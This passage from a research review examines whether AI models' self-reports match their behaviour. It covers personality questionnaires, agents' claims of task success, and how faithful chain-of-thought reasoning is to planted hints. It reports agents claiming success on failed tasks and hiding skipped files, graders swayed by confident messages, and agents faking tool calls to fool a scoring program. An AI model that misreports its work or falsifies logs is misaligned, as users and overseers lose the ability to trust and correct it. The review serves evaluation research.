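In people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20, so it may be unfair to expect more from a model. A person's stated intention to do a particular thing correlates more strongly with doing it, at about 0.47 on average. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it.

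The researchers used the same four kinds of task as Han and colleagues. For each task they wrote questions about two policies. In the card game, for instance, the policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the sycophancy test they were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. The model used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements on topics such as its attitude to the policy and its intention to follow it. It then did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to act consistently with its answers.

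With 27 combinations of settings and two policies, each of the 11 models provided about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. The behavioural score measured how closely the model had followed the policy in the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the correlation within each model and then averaged the models' correlations. They averaged them on the Fisher scale,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

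because the uncertainty of z depends only on the number of observations and not on the size of the correlation r.

The table shows the strongest broad trait for each task and the strongest of the specific measures that the researchers had chosen for it.

| Task | Broad trait, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
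| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.09 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a shared conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 on the first three tasks, which is within the range for people. The broad traits predicted almost nothing. Only three of their 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

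The average doesn't show how much the models differ. Over all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for Qwen3 235B, but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation also depends on the question asked. Under the theory, perceived social pressure should best predict sycophancy, but its correlation was only 0.19, compared with 0.47 for intention.

### What the correlations are made of

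In three of the four tasks, the data form two separate clusters, one for each policy. The correlation of 0.67 mostly reflects the difference between these clusters, rather than a gradual relationship in which slightly stronger agreement goes with slightly more of the behaviour.

In the case of sycophancy, the models hardly ever gave way to the opposing opinion after questions about independent judgement, but they gave way 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain. Their behaviour therefore fitted the first policy almost perfectly and the second less than half the time. A model that also agreed more strongly with the first policy would show a high correlation between its stated agreement and its behaviour, even if the exact strength of that agreement gave an evaluator no information.

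Kocielnik and colleagues tested for a gradual relationship by correlating the difference between a model's answers about the two policies, under the same settings, with the difference in behaviour. Subtracting one answer from the other also removes agreement bias, because a habit of agreeing raises both equally. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game and fell to −0.02 for sycophancy. Only the card game's link, which had looked the weakest of the three, clearly remains under this test. The test does not work for honesty, because the two policies there (matching confidence to the evidence and keeping confidence stable) are not opposites.

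The negative correlation for implicit bias may also have a simple cause. The models showed nearly the same strong bias whichever policy the questions described. If they agreed more with unbiased than with intuitive categorisation, as their training would encourage, their behaviour would score low for the policy they endorsed and high for the other one. That alone would produce a strong negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result with people whose effort to suppress a bias makes it stronger, but it could arise without any such effort. When the researchers compared matched pairs using the raw bias scores, the correlation was only 0.16.

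### Moving the questionnaire to another conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings but put the questions and the task in separate conversations, because a model in ordinary use does not fill in a questionnaire just before each task. The link disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. For the card game, the drop from 0.22 to 0.12 could be due to chance.

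Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14, although it was the only model whose traits had clearly matched the human pattern in Han and colleagues' study. A model that does well on one kind of self-report may therefore do poorly on another. Even the correlation that remained for honesty comes mainly from three models at 0.86 or more, while seven of the others were at 0.15 or below.

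For sycophancy, the models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour changed. With no questionnaire in the conversation, they gave way to the opposing opinion 55% of the time on average. Several models that had almost never given way after the questions about independence did so in 75% to 100% of cases without them. A safety evaluator who put those questions and the test in the same conversation would have seen very little of these models' usual sycophancy.

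Kocielnik and colleagues propose two causes for a link between what a model reports and what it does. One is a stable tendency from training that shapes both the model's answers and its behaviour, so it should persist across separate conversations. The other is priming, in which the model acts in line with its earlier answers because they and the questions are still in the conversation when the task begins. Priming disappears when the task moves to a new conversation.

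To see which cause dominates, they measured how far the answers and the behaviour each shifted between the two policies, in standard deviations, and divided the first by the second:

ratio = shift in self-report / shift in behaviour

A low ratio means that the questions change what the model does more than what it reports, which suggests priming. The ratio was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for the card game, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. The tasks are in the same order when ranked by the size of the correlation in separate conversations. This fits the theory, but four tasks would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, and the comparison treats the negative correlation for implicit bias as one that persisted in separate conversations.

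The behaviour also changed when the questions did not mention it. After the Big Five Inventory, models gave way to the opposing opinion only 17% of the time, compared with 55% without a questionnaire. They also turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Asking a model about itself can therefore alter the behaviour the evaluator is about to measure. The experiment does not separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers. A further test could do so by keeping the questions in the conversation, replacing the model's answers with the opposite ones and checking which answers its behaviour matches.

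When models played the 30 characters, their answers became more consistent between conversations, but no model that had lost the link regained it. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Can self-reports rank models?

All the correlations in the table are within models, so they don't show whether a buyer can use self-reports to choose between models. To find out, Kocielnik and colleagues split each self-report into two parts:

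behaviour = constant + W × (self-report − the model's average self-report) + B × (the model's average self-report) + error

W measures whether a model's behaviour changes along with its own answers, and B measures whether models with higher average answers show more of the behaviour. For attitude to honesty in a shared conversation, W was 0.47 and B was 0.14. The uncertainty range for B is wide, from −0.40 to 0.67, because there were only 11 models.

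The broad traits showed the reverse pattern. W was close to zero for all of them, but a few values of B were large. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, as people do (0.63, range 0.21 to 1.05). Models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected from people. A developer might still learn something from the Big Five about how models differ, but two significant results, only one of them in the expected direction, are weak evidence.

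Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports remain useful for choosing a model, and attribute the surviving link for honesty to stable differences between models. But in their own data from separate conversations, W for honesty was 0.44 and B was −0.07, so the link comes from changes within models. The larger comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues also gives little reason to trust a ranking based on self-reports, and Contreras found that 25 models' self-reports barely tracked human ratings of their behaviour.

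### Better than guessing

Some results are more favourable to self-report. *AgentHabit* (2026) recorded how 14 models carried out everyday tasks as agents and identified each model's most common behaviour on 23 points, such as what it does when it cannot meet all of a user's requirements. The study then had each model choose the option that best described its typical behaviour, asking every question ten times with the options in a new order. The answers matched the observed behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

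A model can predict its own behaviour better than chance without self-knowledge. If most AI agents handle a situation the same way, a model can often be right about itself by describing a typical agent. A stricter test would have each model also predict how the other models behave, and check whether its predictions about itself are more accurate.

Fine-tuning experiments, which train a model further on a chosen set of examples, provide the best evidence that a model can report a tendency nobody has described to it. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour. The models could afterwards describe it when asked about themselves. Training changed the models' behaviour first and their self-reports followed, whereas persona prompts changed what models reported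 but had little effect on what they did.

These models had learned one strong and unusual habit, though, whereas evaluators normally want to measure weaker tendencies that vary with the situation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) applied the stricter kind of test to knowledge of grammar. It checked whether a model's answers about sentences matched its own probabilities for those sentences better than those of a very similar model, and found no evidence that the model had special access to its own knowledge.

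## What agents say about work they have just done

An agent's statements about work it has finished are easier to check than its statements about its own character. If an agent reports that it has cancelled an order, an evaluator can look up the order. These reports also affect users directly, because someone who hands a task to an agent may read only its final message.

### Claims and outcomes

Suppose agent A attempts 100 tasks and completes 60. It claims success in all 60 completed runs and in 32 of the 40 failed runs (80%). Comparing each claim with the environment's final state sorts the runs into four groups.

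| Agent A (invented figures) | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 60 | 32 (false successes) |
| Agent admits failure | 0 | 8 |

Going by its own claims, agent A appears to have completed 92 tasks. Agent B completes 65 tasks and claims success in only 30% of its 35 failures, so about 75 of its runs look successful. B is the better agent, but A appears far ahead in the self-reports.

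In general,

claimed success rate = s × u + (1 − s) × f

where s is the true success rate, u is the share of successes that the agent claims, and f is the share of failures that it claims as successes. If both agents claim all their successes, the one that admits fewer failures always comes out on top. A admits 8 and B admits 24 or 25. An agent can therefore rise in this ranking by hiding its failures as well as by avoiding them.

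The share f measures how candid an agent is about failure, but a user who has just read "done" needs to know how often such claims are false. Of A's 92 claims of success, 32 (35%) were false, compared with 14% of B's. The two measures can differ widely. An agent that completes 95 of 100 tasks but claims success on all 100 has an f of 100%, yet only 5% of its claims are false.

Both measures will count an accurate claim as a false success if a faulty check rejects correct work.

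### Failures reported as successes

In the customer-service runs that Advani analysed, the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Qwen tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was also much lower for telecom tasks (3%) than for retail (47%) or airline tasks (45%). In telecom, the simulated customer can check the result independently, so an agent may be less likely to claim a repair that the customer can see has failed. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the data include just one such domain.

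Those figures depend on keyword patterns to identify claims. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as shopping, music and payments, doesn't need them because the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it stops. Scripted tests check the apps separately. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

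The 75.8% does not apply to all AppWorld failures. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no verdict. Advani also left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, even if they had failed. The models, which also include GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are old by 2026 standards.

When agents failed the easiest AppWorld tasks, they falsely claimed success 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success seem to have stopped too soon. They made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. An agent that rarely fails at easy tasks may therefore still not admit the failures that do occur.

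### When the grader believes the agent

Confident closing messages raised the completion scores that Advani's five model graders gave. The graders were also poor at telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1.

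No grader scored above 0.64 with any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, when Advani removed the closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Removing the message made almost no difference to Llama 3.3 70B's score and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Claude scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never saw.

Advani also paired false successes with honest failures. The graders rated the false success as more complete in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect grader would have favoured neither.

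Some of this gap is reasonable, since an agent's admission is good evidence that it failed, but a confident message is weaker evidence of success. In a preliminary test, Advani took failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing messages in a confident style. This changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, although the agent's work was unchanged.

A grader's agreement with a self-report therefore doesn't always confirm it. Suppose a grader in the invented example marks every admitted failure as a failure but accepts half of the false claims of success. It will credit agent A with 76 completed tasks and agent B with about 70. This removes half the error, but A still ranks first. An evaluator who saw both sources rank A first might become more confident in the wrong ranking.

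Hiding the closing message is not enough to make a grader reliable. AppWorld's agents don't write one, so the graders saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, and the best grader scored 0.537. The graders tended to take a long sequence of calls as a sign of success, even when none of the calls changed anything.

Advani got better results with a much simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise words and phrases typical of false success. It scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks outside its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best grader. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The program can help people decide which runs to check first, but it cannot replace checking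 the database.

### Current agents with robot arms

Newer agents also report failures as successes, but how often they do so depends heavily on the test. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. Each agent attempted each of 25 tasks three times. It ended each attempt with a function call reporting whether it had succeeded, and a hidden check then determined whether the report was correct.

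| Agent | Tasks completed (of 75) | Success claimed | Failures claimed as success | Failures admitted | Failures with no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55 | 57 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference software | 37 | 49 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |

Ranking the three agents by their claims gives the correct order, but it shrinks Astra's lead over Opus 5 with the reference software from 18 runs to 8. A slightly stronger rival that reported its work the way Opus 5 does could have ranked above Astra on claims alone.

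When Opus 5 failed a task and gave a verdict on its work, it claimed success 48% of the time in both Claude Code and the reference software. Across all its failures, the rate was 27% in Claude Code and 34% in the reference software. These rates differ because of runs that hit a limit on time or tool calls before the agent could give a verdict. Missing verdicts are a much bigger problem for Claude Sonnet 5, which made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts. Counting those runs as either honest failures or false claims would reflect the limits more than the model's honesty.

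*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a second robot benchmark, tested Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on 30 simulated tasks. Astra claimed completion in 70.9% of its failures, compared with 15% in Lyu and colleagues' study. The tasks and tools differ in many ways, so the cause is uncertain, but the form of the report may be one factor. Lyu and colleagues asked for an explicit verdict of success or failure, while *RUIBench* let the agent declare the task complete or give up. Using both forms on the same tasks would show how much this matters.

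Bai and colleagues' figures also show a small version of the reversal in the invented example. Claude Code claimed completion more often than Codex (94.6% of runs compared with 91.8%), but more of its claims were false (26.0% compared with 21.8%). Codex therefore completed slightly more runs, about 71.8% compared with 70.0%. A gap of less than two points could easily be due to chance. Codex also led in the larger set of 1,950 simulated runs per agent, by 72.2% to 70.1%.

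Many of these errors were avoidable. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh copy of a model only the last camera images the agent had received before making a false claim. The copy identified the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's cases and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, it was a copy of the same model that had made the claim. The agents had made most of their false claims (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex) without looking at the scene again.

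Telling agents when a single action had failed helped only a little. On a smaller set of runs, automatic checks of each grasp and placement reduced the share of failures that agents reported as successes from 87.5% to 81.2%. Adding automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but did not raise the completion rate. Checks of individual actions can miss failures in which a robot places every block as planned but builds the wrong thing.

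### When the environment misleads the agent

An agent may sincerely report success because a website falsely indicated that the task had succeeded. The browser tests in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* include this kind of deception, along with slow pages, decoys and temporary errors. For each of six agents, between 54% and 85% of the runs it declared finished on altered websites had failed.

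These percentages are shares of the runs declared finished, whereas Advani's are shares of the runs that failed. Four of the six agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished, so their declarations gave almost no information about which runs had worked, and their share of false declarations was simply their failure rate. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those declarations, respectively, were false. Although these two declared fewer runs finished, their declarations were no more accurate than those of the best of the other four agents.

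Forged confirmations affected 16% of the runs on altered sites, and 70% of those runs failed. An agent that believes such a message has been careless, since it could have reloaded the page, but it has not misreported what it saw. Declaring a run finished also doesn't always mean claiming that it succeeded. The figures are therefore much better evidence of how far a user can rely on "finished" when a website doesn't work as it should than of the agent's honesty.

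### Reports that contradict the agent's own record

Overclaiming is narrower than false success. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened, even if the task succeeds. An agent that believes a forged confirmation and reports success has produced a false success without overclaiming, because nothing in its transcript contradicts its report.

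*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, and reviewing code in three different settings. Every job is feasible, and all the files fit within each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The prompt includes a request to explain what the review covered. Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews.

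A program checked the log to see which files had reached the agent, counting a file if at least one line unique to it appeared there. A model grader, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final report and the list of missed files, and decided whether the agent had admitted missing them. This avoids much of the problem that Advani found, because the grader does not have to judge what the agent did. The grader still has to interpret the report's wording, and it could be more lenient with other Claude models.

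Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and did not mention the missed files in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. The table shows five of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
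| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but it usually didn't mention the files it had missed. If these omissions count as misleading, 76% of its incomplete reviews misled the user, compared with 59% of Opus 5's. Sonnet 5 made more false claims than Fable 5 over all 100 runs, but only because it left more reviews incomplete. Among incomplete reviews, Fable 5 made a false claim in 74% and Sonnet 5 in 64%.

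The researchers had planted defects in the files to test whether these gaps mattered. Agents that claimed a complete review without opening every file missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Another 1,200 runs tested whether more thorough work leads to more accurate reports. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the same jobs and were told either to delegate parts of the review to other agents or not to delegate. The instruction to delegate increased the number of reviews that covered every file, but it did not make the agents more candid about what they had left out. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

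The benchmark measures coverage leniently, which makes the agents look better. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines, and the benchmark does not check whether those agents exaggerated how closely they had read. The choice of jobs, however, raises the rates. The researchers used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The 80.4% is therefore a finding about long, tedious reviews, not about agents' work in general.

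### Errors in ordinary coding reports

Reports from everyday programming are less extreme but often contain mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* uses SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and agents. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the labels. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more such claims in 57 of those.

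Many of the errors occur alongside real work. In one conversation, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) that the user wanted updated had not changed. Test results would not have exposed this error, because the tests had passed. In another conversation, the agent reported that a list of pending jobs had grown from 6 to 14, when it had grown to 10.

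To see which errors are most common, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of these claims. Its share of errors in all reports could be lower, because users are more likely to notice a program that still crashes than a wrong explanation of why it crashed. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time, with a median time of 5.6 minutes.

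The study also tested a model grader, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in a report and compare each one with the log, guided by the types of error the researchers had found. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Checking a report claim by claim seems to work much better than asking for an overall impression. However, the same team designed the checker and supplied the labels, so some of the agreement may come from a shared view of what counts as unfaithful.

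### Field rates with different denominators

Other estimates from real use look incompatible with the 37%. An analysis of 8,600 coding sessions, taken from SWE-chat and the analysts' own work, found that agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and attributes 22.58% of misalignment episodes to inaccurate self-reporting.

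The 2% is the share of sessions with a severe case, meaning that the agent blatantly misled the user or caused serious harm, for example by putting untested code into production. A model grader applied these criteria, and a second model argued against each severe verdict before it was accepted. The 37% counts any unsupported claim in a single report, including a wrong number in a list. Since much of the data comes from the same collection, the different thresholds probably explain most of the gap.

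The 22.58% has yet another denominator, the episodes in which something had already gone wrong, so it cannot show how often a typical session contains a false report. It could rise just because other kinds of misalignment became rarer. The study of work reports started from 1,221 annotations in this category. If those are all the cases, they occur in at most 5.9% of the 20,574 sessions.

That rate would still leave out any false report that nobody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts an episode only if the developer visibly objects or corrects the agent. This rule guards against mistaking an honest report for a false one when the log has gaps, since a developer who was there may know what the agent did. Among the unsupported allegations against agents in the paper, the largest group (35.68%) accused an agent of not doing something that it may have done outside the recorded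 chat. But the developer has to check the work to notice a false report, and a convincing one can persuade them not to check, so it goes uncounted.

### Training agents to admit failure

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests two ways training might teach an agent to overclaim. The grader may be unable to distinguish finished work from a convincing account of it, so the agent loses reward if it admits the work is unfinished. Alternatively, the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does what it reports. Training then never teaches it whether the work or the report matters, and a gap between them appears only when the work becomes long or tedious.

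The two explanations have different remedies. If the grader is the problem, it needs better evidence, such as the log. If the tasks are too easy, training needs tasks that the agent cannot finish, with a reward for saying so. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

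The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that work. They claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and gave a misleading report in 93.6%. These rates are a reason to doubt that honesty learned on impossible tasks carries over to admitting that one has skipped part of a feasible task, which may be a different skill. They do not prove that the training failed, because nobody has tested the same models without it.

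OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions" separates the reward for the report from the reward for the task. After answering, the model writes an account of whether it followed its instructions. Its reward for this account depends only on honesty, so admitting a fault does not reduce its reward for the answer. In principle this removes the incentive to hide a failure, but a person or model still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge is a model without access to the log, a confident denial may be as persuasive as a confident claim of success.

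To test whether such training works, an evaluator needs runs where other evidence shows what the model did. The evaluator has to measure the share of real faults the model admits and also count its confessions to faults that never happened, because a model that confessed to everything would score 100% on the first measure. If misbehaviour is rare, these false confessions could outnumber the true ones.

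Rewarding agents for reports that match the log could also give them a reason to falsify the log. A log can expose a false report only if the agent that wrote the report cannot edit the log. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them expected the scoring program to inspect their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

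## The same records scored by different rules

Studies of false reports can find different rates because they use different agents, tasks and denominators. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, researchers can score one stored set of outputs under several rules. The behaviour is then fixed, so any change in the rate must come from the rule.

### Three rates for the same reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor AI systems hope to learn from it what influenced the answer. This works only if the influence appears in the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same collection of reasoning in three ways to see how stable measurements of this are.

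The collection comes from Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026). Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the wrong answer was B, for example, one hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. Others said that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation, that the grading program would mark B as correct, or that B had been obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Another put B in a fake answer-key tag. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, then scored whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

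| Scoring rule | What counts as acknowledging the hint | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | The text matches one of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Patterns plus panel | The text matches a pattern, or at least two of three model graders accept it | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | This model grader decides that the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The second rule cannot give a lower rate than the first, because the panel reviews only the cases that match no pattern. The keyword figure is less certain than the other two, because the keyword rates Young gives for each kind of hint average about 82%, not 74.4%.

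Six of the twelve models show how unevenly the rules differ.

| Model | Keyword patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rank with panel | Rank with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 5 | 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9 | 3 |
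| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 | 12 |

Sonnet scored Qwen3.5-27B 30.6 points lower than the panel rule did, and OLMo-3.1-32B 9.1 points higher. A uniform drop of 12.9 points would have left the ranking unchanged. The rank correlation between the two rules is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

Qwen and OLMo-3.1-32B account for most of the disagreement. The rank correlation between the two rules is 0.93 for the other ten models. In *Lie to Me*, Young calls the relative rankings stable across the two rules, which is fair for those ten but misleading for Qwen and OLMo. Qwen fell largely because Sonnet found that Qwen's reasoning acknowledged only 24.2% of the hints about a professor, compared with 96.4% of the hints about the grading program.

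Young observes that the cheapest rule (keywords) and the most expensive (Sonnet) give the closest overall rates, 4.7 points apart. For individual models, however, the keyword rate ranges from 23.4 points below Sonnet's to 29.2 points above it, and these differences largely cancel out in the average.

The rates also depend on which part of the record a rule covers. With a simpler keyword list, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a user who sees only the final answers would conclude that this model never discloses a hint.

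### The professor hints, case by case

The panel rule's verdicts differed most from Sonnet's on cases with professor hints, which make up a fifth of all cases but account for two-thirds of the overall gap. Comparing the two verdicts on each case sorts the cases into four groups.

| Professor hints | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns plus panel: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
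| Patterns plus panel: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The two rules gave the same verdict in 1,149 of 2,034 cases (1,095 + 54), a raw agreement of 56.5%. The panel rule accepted 97.2% of the cases and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still match in 53.7% of cases, with both accepting in 52.4% (0.972 × 0.539) and both rejecting in 1.3% (0.028 × 0.461).

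Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, anything below 0.20 counts as "slight" agreement.

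The low kappa comes almost entirely from how many cases each rule accepted. The totals in the table show that Sonnet accepted only 1,097 cases and the panel rule rejected only 56, so the two could have agreed on at most 1,153. That would give a kappa of 0.064, and the actual value is close to this limit. Sonnet also rejected 54 of the 56 cases that the panel rule rejected, when chance would predict about 26, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the two rules were responding to unrelated things.

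McNemar's test asks whether two rules applied to the same cases have different underlying rates. It uses only the cases on which they split. If the rates were equal, the 885 split cases should divide roughly evenly, with about 442 in each direction. The test statistic is

(883 − 2)² / (883 + 2) = 877

If the rates were equal, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The statistic doesn't show which rule is right. It also grows with the number of cases, so ten times as many cases in the same proportions would raise it to about 8,770 and leave kappa unchanged.

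For the hints about the grading program, the overall rates were close, at 80.6% for the panel rule and 77.7% for Sonnet. But the rules disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%). The panel rule alone accepted 313 of these and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so most of the disagreement cancelled out in the totals. Kappa was 0.42, the highest for any kind of hint. The gap between the overall rates is only 2.9 points, but it is well beyond chance (McNemar's statistic = 12.7).

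Kappa was low for a different reason with the hints about an earlier conversation. The rules differed over which cases to accept as well as how many, so kappa was only 0.11, when it could have reached 0.40 given the totals.

### Different definitions and different errors

Two rules may disagree because they measure different constructs, or because they measure the same construct but make different mistakes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour in AI systems, and set two conditions for comparing the resulting rates.

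The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the rates to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The comparison would be meaningless even if both figures were exact.

The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each rate to measure accurately what it is meant to measure. The formula for an agent's claimed success rate also applies here, with the grader's errors in place of the agent's. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the grader is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each misbehave in exactly half of their outputs, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, and the gap comes entirely from the grader's errors. These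 figures imply that the grader flags 90% of the real cases and 30% of the others for one system, but 76% and 16% for the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example involving Claude 2.1. Both a rule-based grader and GPT-4 often mistook the model's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models.

Young attributes the disagreement about planted hints to differing definitions. The keyword patterns detect a mention of the hint, while Sonnet judges whether the answer depended on it. In one typical case, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the reasoning presents the answer as the model's own conclusion.

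The better definition depends on the purpose. A mention of the hint may be enough for a monitor searching reasoning for signs of outside influence, who then knows where to look more closely, but not for someone who wants a true account of why the model chose B. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so the claim that it reached B independently is doubtful.

Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, however. *Lie to Me* reports that the panel and Sonnet received the same prompt, which asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The panel rule rejects a case only if no keyword matches and the panel votes no, so the panel and Sonnet gave opposite answers to the same question in all 722 cases that Sonnet alone accepted. These are 26% of the 2,768 cases on which the rules disagreed. The panel may have missed some acknowledgements because it read at most 4,000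 characters of each model's reasoning.

Only the panel rule accepted the other 2,046 cases. Going by Young's overall rates, the panel itself accepted at most about 840 cases, so at least 1,200 of these disagreements began with a keyword match. In those, one rule counted a mention of the hint while the other judged dependence on it, so different definitions are a plausible explanation. The published counts are not enough to divide the rest.

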